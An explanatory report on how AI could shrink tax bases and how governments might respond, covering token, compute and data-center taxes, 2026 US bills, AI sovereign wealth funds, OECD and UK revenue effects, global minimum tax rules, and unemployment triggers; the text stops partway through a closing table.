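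### Taxes on computing power, tokens and data centers

Other proposals would tax AI specifically. A compute tax would apply to computing power or the hardware that supplies it. A token tax would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. AI companies already count tokens to bill customers.

Korinek and Lockwood judge these taxes by whether they fall on capital or consumption. A compute tax falls on capital, so they would use it mainly in the later stage, when AI systems keep much of what they produce. A token tax is a consumption tax only if businesses don't pay it. If a law firm paid tax on the AI it used for research, it would pass on some of the cost to a client such as a bank, which would pass it on to borrowers. The tax would also penalize businesses for using a lot of AI, even when that was the most efficient way to work.

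Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments could enforce token taxes through existing infrastructure for governing computing power. They add that a tax at the point of sale would collect revenue where people use AI, even if the data center is in another country. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said the company would be willing to pay a 10 percent token tax, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

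Tokens are a problematic unit to tax because, as Wamhoff and colleagues explain, each AI company defines its own, and two models can divide the same prompt into different numbers of them. A fixed tax per token would encourage companies to switch to larger tokens. A tax set as a percentage of the sales price would avoid that, but would hardly differ from an ordinary sales tax on AI services.

A tax on replacing workers would be even harder to administer. It would clearly apply to a call center that installs chatbots and dismisses its staff, but less clearly to a law firm that gradually hires fewer junior lawyers. A new competitor that never employed anyone would escape the tax.

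Gordon and Patel argue that a tax high enough to slow AI's spread would shrink its own base and reduce economic growth somewhat, while a tax that raised a lot of money would probably do little to slow AI. They also warn of a "fiscal illusion", in which voters think a narrow tax has solved the debt problem. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the compute tax back to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots and argues that supporters overlook the economic costs.

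The available revenue figures support the doubts about scale. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposes a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. That is about 0.03 percent of federal receipts.

### The bills so far

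The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) contains the most detailed token tax proposal. Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats introduced it in the U.S. Congress on August 6. While unemployment is at or below 5 percent, large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care through a new Work Protection Administration.

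Because the rate is tied to unemployment, the tax would raise little if AI destroyed few jobs. But the starting rates are low compared with the possible need. Public jobs for everyone displaced in scenario 3 would cost about $135 billion a year by the earlier estimate. At 3 percent, the tax would raise that much only if AI companies had $4.5 trillion in annual revenue. Unemployment in scenario 3 would be about 5.4 percent, just high enough to trigger a rate increase.

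Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs one would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Tax authorities would have to work out why the company had employed fewer people, just as officials had difficulty deciding whether trade had caused a layoff.

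Congress had not enacted any of the federal proposals below by early December 2026.

| Proposal or law | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | Takes half of the shares in large AI companies | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (Warner) | Restricts immediate deductions for data centers | Introduced in July 2026 |
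| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar) | Taxes tokens or AI revenue | Introduced in August 2026 |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Salinas) | Taxes data centers' electricity | Introduced in August 2026 |
| Data center tax plan (Wyden) | Ends federal tax breaks for data centers and taxes their operators' gross receipts | White paper in August 2026 |
| AI Horizon Fund (Kelly) | Taxes technology companies to help workers | Proposed legislation in September 2026 |
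| Virginia electricity tax | Taxes data centers' electricity | Enacted in June 2026 |
| Minnesota sales tax change | Ends an exemption for data centers' electricity | In effect since July 2025 |

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had earlier suggested the AI Horizon Fund without settling on a tax to pay for it. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that the plan became a legislative proposal in September. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a charge on the electricity that large AI data centers use. Wamhoff and colleagues note that such a charge could miss data centers that generate their own power, since utility companies don't meter it.

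States have gone further than Congress. Virginia approved the first statewide tax aimed specifically at data centers' electricity use but still gives the industry a much larger tax break, according to Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. Scott (2026) reported in October, in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*, that the new revenue has been slow to arrive. Several other states have repealed or changed their sales tax exemptions for data centers, which could add 7 percent or more to the cost of new projects, according to Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*. Cohn (2026) reported in June, in *States introduce AI tax changes*, that state lawmakers were also introducing bills aimed at the use of AI.

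### Should AI have its own taxes?

Ramzanali's 34 options include ten taxes on data centers, ten on AI companies and their products, and smaller groups for chips, data and automation. The last five are general reforms, such as a VAT and higher corporate taxes. Ramzanali does not recommend any single approach, and neither do Wamhoff and colleagues. They divide the options into broader taxes on capital, taxes on AI's particular harms, and public ownership. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list harms such as pressure on local environments and the displacement of artists, but they argue that correcting harms is not the only reason to tax AI.

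Ramzanali argues that governments should act because AI "has almost certainly cost the public fisc far more than it has contributed". Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and AI also benefited from decades of government research. The argument is fair for corporate tax, but it leaves out the tax that employees and shareholders pay. According to Marsden, budget analysts in California raised their revenue projections by $53 billion over three years, largely because of capital gains connected with AI.

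Muresianu, writing for the Tax Foundation, opposes special taxes on AI and compares them to a 19th-century tax meant to slow down railroads. Muresianu disputes the claim that the tax code favors machines, because companies can deduct every dollar they pay their workers. Wamhoff and colleagues disagree and compare a $500,000 machine with a worker who earns $500,000 over ten years. If the company borrows to buy the machine, it can deduct the whole price at once and repay the loan over a decade. At a 21 percent tax rate and 7 percent interest, the earlier deduction is worth about $26,000.

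The tax system as a whole still favors machines over workers. Wages are subject to payroll tax and income tax, while new equipment that earns a normal return is taxed at about 6 percent. Muresianu is right that companies that pay cash deduct both wages and equipment when they pay for them, but that comparison covers only the company's own tax return.

Muresianu also exaggerates the disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood. The article says they advocate taxes on tokens, robots and digital services, but they would exempt business use as long as people do most of the consuming. Like Muresianu, they favor consumption taxes and a corporate tax that falls on supernormal profits. Gordon and Patel also prefer broader taxes on capital to a tax on AI. Patel revisited the proposals with Aparna Mathur in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (October 2026).

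The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, doubts that AI will displace so many workers so fast that the country can't cope. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, he argues that governments can keep taxing income and consumption even if AI creates new ways to generate them. His argument is persuasive about the kinds of taxes a country needs, but it doesn't settle the rates, and the light taxation of capital in scenario 4 comes mostly from rates, deferral and deductions.

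Tax breaks draw more agreement. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes blocking data centers but would end all their subsidies, because companies would build them anyway. Tax Foundation researchers reject the Warner and Wyden plans to end immediate deductions only for data centers. The researchers would keep the same rules for every industry and tax the resulting profits, according to Leddy.

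### Public ownership

The government already has something like a stake in every profitable company, because it collects 21 percent of taxable profits. Owning shares would give it a claim that is harder to avoid, because companies try to make their taxable profits look small but want their shareholders to do well. A future Congress could also cut the tax rate with a narrow majority, while giving up shares would probably meet more political and legal resistance.

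Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as a form of insurance. If AI made companies much richer at the expense of workers, the shares would gain value as revenue from labor taxes fell. If AI fell short of expectations, the shares would earn little, but the government would still have its tax on wages. The insurance would fail in RAND's scenario of intense competition, in which AI replaces workers but sells for little more than it costs to run. Wages would disappear, and shares in AI companies might not be worth much either.

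#### How the government would get the shares

A government could use borrowed money or tax revenue to buy company shares, or it could require companies to hand them over. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed a one-time tax that generative AI companies would pay in shares. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill from U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, would use this approach on a much larger scale.

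Under the Sanders bill, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. The company would lose no cash, but its existing owners' combined stake would fall from 100% to 50%. Whenever the company later issued more shares, including shares for its employees, it would owe the government an equal number. The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, AI data centers, advanced robotics or computing hardware for AI. A company with other businesses would first have to separate its AI business.

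Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's expected size at $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or about $350 billion. That is around $1,000 per person, one-fifteenth of the basic income payment in the study. The money could go to dividend payments, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

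The bill doesn't specify where this cash would come from. Fast-growing AI companies generally reinvest their money instead of paying large dividends, and under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell shares. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* suggests that the fund could sell shares regularly without losing its influence. But if it sold 5 percent of its holdings every year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 percent in ten years.

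Opponents see the bill as confiscation, and it could discourage future investment. People who fund risky startups accept a high chance of losing their whole investment in return for a small chance of a very large gain. Under the bill, the government would take half of that gain without sharing any of the earlier losses.

OpenAI has also supported a form of public ownership. The Sanders bill quotes the company's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to TaxProf Blog, the plan, which OpenAI published in April 2026, covers both AI companies and the wider group of businesses that use AI. Wider holdings would make the fund less dependent on a few companies and give the public a share of the profits if the businesses that use AI gained more than the companies that build it.

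#### Who would control them

A sovereign wealth fund can invest passively, leaving decisions to the companies' managers, or it can use its votes. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as its stake allowed. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could remove them only for serious failings. No more than four members could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies.

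The commission's directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, competition and the environment as well as financial soundness, and could do so even when it reduced the company's profits. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that government seats on company boards would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating competing companies, but a single owner of half of every major AI company would find it hard to ignore how one company's decisions affect the others.

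Control also conflicts with revenue, because the fund would pay out less if the directors delayed a profitable product to protect jobs. But with a passive fund, a government that depended on AI companies' profits would have a financial reason to regulate them lightly.

#### How the budget would count the risk

Shares earn more than government bonds on average because their owners bear more risk. Suppose the government borrows $1 trillion at 4.5 percent and buys shares with an expected return of 7 percent. If budget projections include the expected return, the purchase seems to earn $25 billion a year, and Congress could spend that money before the government earned it. If the shares lost a third of their value, taxpayers would still owe $1 trillion, but the shares would be worth only about $667 billion. A budget that adjusted for risk would show little or no gain from the purchase itself.

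A fund that received its shares through a tax would have no such debt, but its payouts could still be volatile. The Sanders bill cites the dividend Alaska pays its residents from its oil fund. That dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. Congress would take a risk by relying on an AI fund to pay for permanent programs.

The fund would also have to decide whether to invest in private companies. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent recently, according to an estimate the study cites. A fund that bought only publicly traded shares could miss much of AI's early growth. Investing in startups would be more complicated, and some would fail publicly.

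### Shares for individuals

The government could give people their own shares instead of running a single fund. The study describes two versions. In the more restrictive one, everyone receives a claim on a national fund at birth or when they become an adult. They can't sell it or borrow against it, and in old age they exchange it for a regular income. In the freer version, each young adult receives shares in an index fund that covers the whole US stock market. They can sell at any time, perhaps with a penalty before retirement.

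The restrictive version is cheaper to run and protects people from bad investment decisions, but they may not feel that they own anything. The freer version gives them real property, but they may sell too early or invest badly. A compromise would allow withdrawals for certain events. In either version, individual ownership would spread capital income without putting government directors on company boards.

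About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, so giving each of them $10,000 in shares would cost about $40 billion annually. If the shares earned 5 percent a year after inflation, each account would be worth about $99,000 in today's money at age 65. The main weakness is the delay. An account opened for an 18-year-old in 2027 would do little for a 50-year-old who lost a job to AI that year, unless the government also gave shares to older adults, which would cost much more at the start.

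## Does the warning hold outside the US federal government?

Although Dynan and colleagues modeled only the US federal budget, the warning fits some other countries better than it fits the United States. Many of these countries tax wages more heavily, and they would buy much of their AI from American companies whose profits they mostly can't tax. But a value-added tax (VAT) gives other developed countries some protection.

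### How other countries raise revenue

The table compares the UK and the US federal government with the 2023 average for members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. The average comes from the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), which provides comparable tax figures.

| Percent of revenue | OECD average | UK | US federal government |
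|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax and social contributions | 49 | Almost 50 | 87 |
| VAT | 21 | About 17 | 0 |
| Corporate income tax | 12 | About 9 | 7 |

The British figures are approximate. The first comes from *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI*, an opinion article from Progress. The other two follow from forecasts for 2030-31 in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's closest counterpart to CBO. The American column leaves out states and cities, which raise a lot of money from sales and property taxes.

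Wage taxes supply a smaller share of revenue in the average OECD country than in the United States, but they are often higher because total taxes are higher. The OECD (2026) measures the "tax wedge", all the tax that workers and employers pay on a job, minus cash benefits, as a percentage of what the job costs the employer. For a single worker on average pay, the wedge is 35.1 percent in the average member country and 52.5 percent in Belgium. At these rates, if an employer eliminated a job that cost €60,000 a year, the government would lose about €31,500 a year in Belgium and about €21,000 in the average country.

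Governments have recently come to depend more on these taxes. The tax wedge for the average single worker rose in 24 of the 38 countries in 2025. Social contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with data for 2024, according to the OECD (2025).

### A British estimate

In July 2026 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility estimated what would happen to tax revenue if AI moved a great deal of income from workers to companies. In its scenario, wages and salaries fall from 40 percent of GDP in 2030-31 to 20 percent in 2075-76, while GDP stays the same as in the baseline. Tax revenue ends up at under 35 percent of GDP instead of about 38 percent, a difference of nearly 4 percentage points.

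The result follows from two average tax rates, 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits. The British government therefore loses 19 pence on each pound that moves from wages to profits. When income equal to 20 percent of GDP moves, the loss is 3.8 percent of GDP. In the earlier example of a $100 economy, the US government loses 9.3 cents on each dollar that moves. The comparison is rough, because the American rates include an allowance for evasion and leave out state taxes.

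Halving the wage share is an extreme assumption, at the upper end of published scenarios. On a broader measure, labor's share of British income has stayed around 55 percent since the mid-1980s, while computers and the internet spread. The agency estimates that AI could replace the work of about 10 percent of the British workforce over the next ten years and make another 30 percent more productive.

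Assuming that AI adds nothing to GDP also makes the outcome look worse than it would be in a boom. By a rough calculation, the government would collect as many pounds as in the baseline if the economy were 11 percent larger in 2075-76, which would take a little over 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year for 45 years. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects AI to add about 0.2 points a year to productivity growth, but only over the next decade, and it also considered values from less than 0.1 to 0.8.

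VAT would replace only a little of the lost revenue. Suppose £100 of wages becomes profit for a British shareholder, and VAT takes 10% of what people spend. After income tax, the worker had £54 and paid £5.40 in VAT. The shareholder has £73 and pays £7.30 in VAT if they spend it all. The extra £1.90 replaces a tenth of the £19 that the government lost. If the shareholder spent only half the money, VAT would bring in £3.65, less than the worker paid. A shareholder who lived and shopped abroad would pay no British VAT.

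Korinek and Lockwood propose raising consumption taxes to replace taxes on labor, so these numbers don't contradict their case. Leaving an existing VAT at its current rate gives much weaker protection.

### Pensions that rise with pay

The British state pension rises each year by the highest of average earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 percent, while a retiree's Social Security benefit rises only with prices. If the British pension rose only with inflation, spending on it in 2075-76 would be lower by 5.4 percent of GDP, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility.

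The agency also tested productivity growth 0.4 percentage point a year above its baseline. Debt reached about 180 percent of GDP in 2075-76 instead of 300 percent. In this test, revenue stayed at the same share of GDP and interest rates did not rise. Public-sector pay, pensions and other benefits kept up with earnings, and public investment kept up with GDP, but other noninterest spending was no higher after inflation than in the baseline.

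When the agency assumed that all noninterest spending would keep pace with GDP, faster growth made only a small difference to the debt. This supports Dynan and colleagues' doubts about the American improvement, which also depends on spending growing more slowly than GDP.

Linking pensions to earnings could help the budget if AI held down pay, because pensions would also grow slowly. They would still rise by at least 2.5 percent a year. If AI eliminated jobs while average pay kept rising, pensions would go up as usual and fewer workers would fund them.

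Britain could collect more from the remaining workers by raising its income tax thresholds only in line with prices. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that this would lift income tax revenue from 12 to 18 percent of GDP by 2075-76 and cut the debt to about 150 percent of GDP. But by the late 2060s, a full-time worker on the minimum wage would pay the 40 percent rate that now applies to higher earners. The estimate assumes that earnings keep growing faster than prices, so it would not hold if AI stopped that growth. The agency quotes International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, who see limited long-term scope to raise British revenue after 2030 without more fundamental tax reform.

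### When the profits are abroad

The British estimate assumes that existing taxes apply to the new profits. That may be wrong for AI, because a country can lose the tax on wages without gaining the right to tax the profits that replace them. Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026) explains that tax treaties, under rules from the 1920s, generally let a government tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence in the country. Google pays more than 80 percent of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*.

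Suppose a British accounting firm uses AI to replace staff who earned £1 million. The table applies the two British tax rates, leaves out the AI supplier's costs and counts any savings as profit kept by the firm.

| What the firm does | British tax (£) |
|---|---|
| Keeps its staff | 460,000 |
| Buys AI from a British supplier for £1 million | 270,000 |
| Buys AI from a foreign supplier for £100,000 | 243,000 |
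| Buys AI from a foreign supplier for £1 million | 0 |

In the last row, the accounting firm makes the same profit as before, because it deducts the cost of the AI just as it deducted the wages. All the income has gone to a company that Britain can't tax.

Price and Suresh found that monopoly prices for AI would limit the US government's losses, but a country that imports its AI does better if competition keeps AI cheap, because its own companies and consumers then keep the savings. The United States could even gain tax revenue from jobs that disappear in other countries, a gain that the Harvard and Brookings study does not include.

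*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues at the Windfall Trust, simulates an "average OECD country" in six scenarios. The Windfall Trust is a nonprofit that studies AI's economic effects. Over ten years, total tax revenue was roughly flat in the best scenario and up to 15 percent lower in the worst. Including the cost of supporting displaced workers, the loss was as much as 28 percent.

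The results vary widely because the simulations use different assumptions, including about where the profits go. In one scenario with a nearly neutral effect on the budget, AI displaced 12 percent of workers but most of the gains stayed with domestic companies and consumers, according to the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*. The simulations are not forecasts, and the rating agency S&P assumes that AI will have no major effect on public finances by the end of the decade, The News' *What AI windfall?* reports.

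Countries will also differ in how much growth they have to offset such losses. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD paper that models the next decade in OECD and Group of 20 economies, projects that productivity gains from AI will vary widely between them. A country could have little growth and still lose wage tax revenue to foreign suppliers.

Many poorer countries depend less on taxing wages and more on taxing companies. Across 135 countries and territories, corporate tax supplied an average of 17.3 percent of tax revenue in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026), compared with 12 percent in the OECD. The greater danger for these governments may be that local companies lose business to foreign AI services.

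### What the global minimum tax does

The global minimum tax, also called Pillar Two, was designed to stop companies from avoiding tax by booking profits in tax havens. Multinational companies with annual revenue above €750 million must pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country where they operate, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. If an AI company books $1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, it owes roughly $100 million in additional tax.

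The low-tax country can collect the top-up itself through a domestic minimum tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries collect it, in proportion to the company's staff and physical assets in each. None of these rules lets a country collect the top-up simply because its residents buy a company's AI.

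President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025. On January 5, 2026, the 147 countries and territories in the negotiations adopted a compromise, the side-by-side package, which lets the minimum tax coexist with the US tax system, according to the Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026). The package exempts American multinationals from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules but not from other countries' domestic minimum taxes, as the FACT Coalition, a US group that campaigns for corporate transparency, explains. So far, only American companies qualify for the exemption.

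The exemption took effect on January 1, 2026, although some countries may need up to a year to write it into law, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Says ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal Will be Applied Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Carve-Out From Global Tax Deal Creates Accounting Headaches* points out that the exemption could lower taxes for American companies in low-tax countries that have no 15 percent minimum of their own. More countries are adopting one. Saudi Arabia will introduce a domestic minimum tax in January 2027, according to Ata's *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027* (2026).

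Most of the new revenue goes to places where multinationals book their profits. Ireland expects €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. A country whose call centers close because of AI would get nothing from these payments. Even if it could collect the full 15 percent on the profits that replaced its workers' wages, it would recover only about a third of the revenue from a 46 percent tax on those wages.

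A second OECD plan, Pillar One, would help countries that buy AI. It would divide a quarter of the largest companies' profits above a 10 percent margin among the countries where they make their sales. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $80 billion on revenue of $200 billion. A 10 percent margin would be $20 billion, so the plan would divide a quarter of the remaining $60 billion, or $15 billion. A country with a tenth of the sales could tax $1.5 billion, which would bring in $375 million at a 25 percent rate.

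Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections, according to the Windfall Trust. In October 2026, the participating countries asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy (Law360, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*). Governments are also negotiating a United Nations tax treaty with a separate protocol on cross-border services, including digital ones (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). Hebous and Klemm (2026, *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*) argue that addressing such cross-border problems and taxing unusually high digital profits would work better than special taxes on AI.

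*The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026), by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, calls for countries to divide all of a multinational's profits by formula, according to where it has its staff, sales and assets. It estimates that this would have raised an additional $300 billion to more than $500 billion. AI's effect on a country's share of the profits would depend heavily on the formula. Suppose a country has 10 percent of a company's staff and 10 percent of its sales, and the formula counts each for half. If AI replaced half of the staff there and none elsewhere, the country's share of the taxable profit would fall from 10 to about 7.6 percent. A formula that used only sales would avoid this.

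### US states and cities

US states already use such formulas among themselves. Most states that tax corporate profits divide a company's US profits mainly or entirely by sales. If 4 percent of an AI company's US sales were to customers in Illinois, Illinois could tax about 4 percent of the company's US profits, even if all its employees lived in California.

States can take little reassurance from the study's 30-year debt projections because almost every state must balance its operating budget. If layoffs reduced a state's revenue for two years, the state would have to use its reserves, raise taxes or cut services during those years. More residents would also qualify for Medicaid, which states help pay for.

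How quickly a state's revenue fell would depend on what it taxes. Oregon relies on income tax and has no general sales tax, so it would lose money as soon as employers stopped withholding tax from wages. Texas has no personal income tax and relies heavily on sales tax, so its revenue would fall only when people without jobs spent less.

Sales taxes offer less protection than a VAT because they usually cover fewer services. A family might pay sales tax on a textbook but not on an AI tutor. Ramzanali's options for states include extending sales taxes to digital goods and taxing cloud computing.

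California taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, so it loses less than the federal government when income moves from pay to gains that investors cash in. Taxing gains this way helped produce the state's recent AI windfall, but after a stock market crash it would have to balance its budget with much less money.

Data centers employ few people once they are running, so they produce little income tax. They benefit local governments mainly through property tax, but many states and localities have given away part of the potential revenue. Ramzanali counts sales tax exemptions and property tax reductions among the tax breaks that help pay for the AI boom.

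Suppose a company spends $300 million on a site and its buildings and $700 million on equipment that loses its value evenly over five years. If the state exempts the equipment from a 6 percent sales tax, it gives up $42 million. A county with a 1 percent property tax would collect about $36 million over the five years, or only $15 million if it exempted the equipment too. The county could therefore gain revenue while the state lost money, and the state would lose a similar amount each time the company replaced its chips.

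## Should governments act now or wait?

Dynan and colleagues end their study by comparing two ways to deal with uncertainty about AI's effects, without calling for a tax overhaul now. Governments could wait until the effects become clearer, or they could start small programs now as insurance and expand them if AI proves very disruptive. Dynan and colleagues give two examples of such programs: a modernized version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the lapsed program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, and modest government purchases of company shares. Congress could also write triggers into law, so that help for workers would start automatically if unemployment stayed above a set level, and share purchases would start if the capital share of income rose above a set level.

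Dynan and colleagues say only that policymakers "might choose" these options. Whether they should do so depends partly on what the programs would cost if AI turned out to be less disruptive. The study does not estimate that cost, but its authors think it "might not be large".

Elmendorf considers Congress "definitely behind" on the subject. He told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of lawmakers grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. He and his co-authors were surprised to find so much speculation about AI's effects and so little work on how fiscal policy might respond.

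### The case for acting early

Governments take a long time to notice an economic change, agree on a response and deliver it. Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the policy discussion about the surge in Chinese imports took place after the damage had become entrenched. Statistics on AI are also patchy. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana told a hearing in July that labor data too often fail to show how AI is changing people's tasks and which jobs will shrink (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). He had introduced a bill the previous December to improve the data and was still seeking support for it.

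Even after Congress acts, help can arrive late. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that many states run unemployment insurance on outdated computer systems. During the pandemic these states took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. In *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, wants Congress to make basic improvements to unemployment insurance before a crisis. Bipartisan commissions have recommended such improvements since 1980.

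Politics could also make later action harder. If the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy owners of capital, as in scenario 4, they may be powerful enough to block higher taxes or public ownership by the time the evidence is conclusive. The study offers no evidence on how likely this is. For now, some AI executives support sharing the gains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, although he said it was against his economic interest, Osmonbekov reports. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when asked whether they supported the taxes proposed in Congress.

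A trigger would help with this problem because, once its conditions were met, it would take effect even if Congress did nothing. To stop it, opponents would have to pass a repeal rather than just block a new law.

Ieong and colleagues warn that countries that wait for proof of mass job losses may be left with only drastic options, such as austerity, capital controls or default. That outcome is less likely in the United States if AI's effects build up as slowly as the study assumes. In scenario 4, only about a tenth of the extra income over 30 years arrives in the first ten years, so a government that waited a decade to raise taxes on capital would miss little of the revenue. Displaced workers would need help sooner, and governments would have more reason to raise taxes early if AI advanced faster than the study assumes.

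### The case for waiting

The main advantage of waiting is that governments could design policies for the problems that actually appear. The four scenarios call for different responses. Retraining, for example, would help much more in scenario 3 than in scenario 4.

An early program could even make the eventual problem worse. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock, after which the labor market recovers, could do harm if the demand for human work falls lastingly, because they tie people's income more closely to employment. Tax credits for companies that keep their staff, for example, preserve jobs during a shock but can also keep unproductive companies in business.

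AEI argues that policymakers should be humble because unemployment is low and nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated. The federal government already spends $1.2 trillion a year on more than 90 programs for people with low incomes. AEI would reform these programs instead of creating new ones, and it fears a repeat of a pandemic program that had widespread fraud. But the pandemic is also a reason to prepare early, since governments had to expand benefits quickly using systems that were not ready.

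Programs can also be hard to end. According to the study, owners of capital may defend their gains, but people who receive a new benefit, and the organizations that deliver it, would have reasons to defend it too. If AI then destroyed few jobs, the government might keep paying for a program it no longer needed.

### Reforms for any scenario

Muresianu, writing for the Tax Foundation, supports only reforms that would be sound whatever AI does. Muresianu opposes designing taxes for a world in which AI replaces all human labor, because "science fiction is not a sound basis for tax reform". The main proposal is a shift toward taxing consumption. Muresianu would also raise the limit on how much companies can deduct for training their staff. Employers currently pay higher unemployment insurance taxes if they have laid off more people. This discourages layoffs, but it also makes companies wary of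 hiring someone who is changing careers and might not work out, so Muresianu would weaken or abolish the rule.

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend that governments start shifting from labor taxes to consumption taxes now, but they think taxes on robots or computing power would be counterproductive until AI systems become far more autonomous. In the meantime, they want governments to build up tax authorities' ability to administer new taxes and to avoid commitments that would be hard to reverse.

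Muresianu agrees with Korinek and Lockwood about consumption taxes but not about preparing for extreme outcomes. Muresianu's rule would exclude most insurance, since a homeowner whose house never burns down would have been better off without fire insurance. Korinek and Lockwood want some protection against unlikely outcomes, so they favor public shareholdings and "windfall clauses", in which companies promise in advance to share the gains from a transformative breakthrough.

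A program can pass both tests if it is useful in ordinary times. Suppose Congress revived TAA at three times its 2021 size, for about $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over ten years. Suppose AI then put 3 million people out of work, and having the program ready saved each of them $10,000 in lost earnings, or $30 billion in total. If the program had achieved nothing before then, the chance of those layoffs would have to be at least two in three to justify its cost. If it had already provided $15 billion in benefits to workers laid off for other reasons, a chance of one in six would be enough. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Dynan and colleagues stress that trade and technology will keep displacing workers even without AI.

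Share purchases work differently because investors bid up share prices as soon as they expect higher profits. If prices tripled before the government started buying, the same money would buy only a third as many shares. A trigger tied to the capital share would probably start the purchases after existing shareholders had received much of the gain. Anthropic similarly argues for giving people investment accounts before any disruption is visible, since the money needs time to grow. Buying early risks overpaying, because today's prices may reflect expectations of profits that companies never earn.

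### How a trigger would work

A trigger needs a statistic, a threshold and a length of time. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes a bill with all three, which Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was planning in February. The bill would start a government-wide response if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters. Federal agencies would then have to prioritize jobs when awarding grants and loans or writing regulations.

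Scenario 3 would not trigger the rule. Unemployment would rise from the recent rate of 4.4 percent to 5.4 percent, just below the threshold, even though roughly 4.4 million more people would be out of work. If unemployment had started at 4.6 percent, the same job losses would have triggered it.

In scenario 4, unemployment would eventually reach 6.4 percent. If it rose at a steady pace over the 30 years, it would take more than 16 years to pass 5.5 percent. By then AI would have left about 8 million people without work, including about 6 million who had stopped looking for a job.

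The table compares this rule with three others. The last column shows how many of the four US recessions since 1990 pushed unemployment past each threshold.

| Proposal | Unemployment threshold (percent) | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Recessions since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar bill: higher tax on AI companies | Above 5 | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Schatz plan: government-wide response | Above 5.5 for two quarters | No | Yes, after about 16 years | 4 of 4 |
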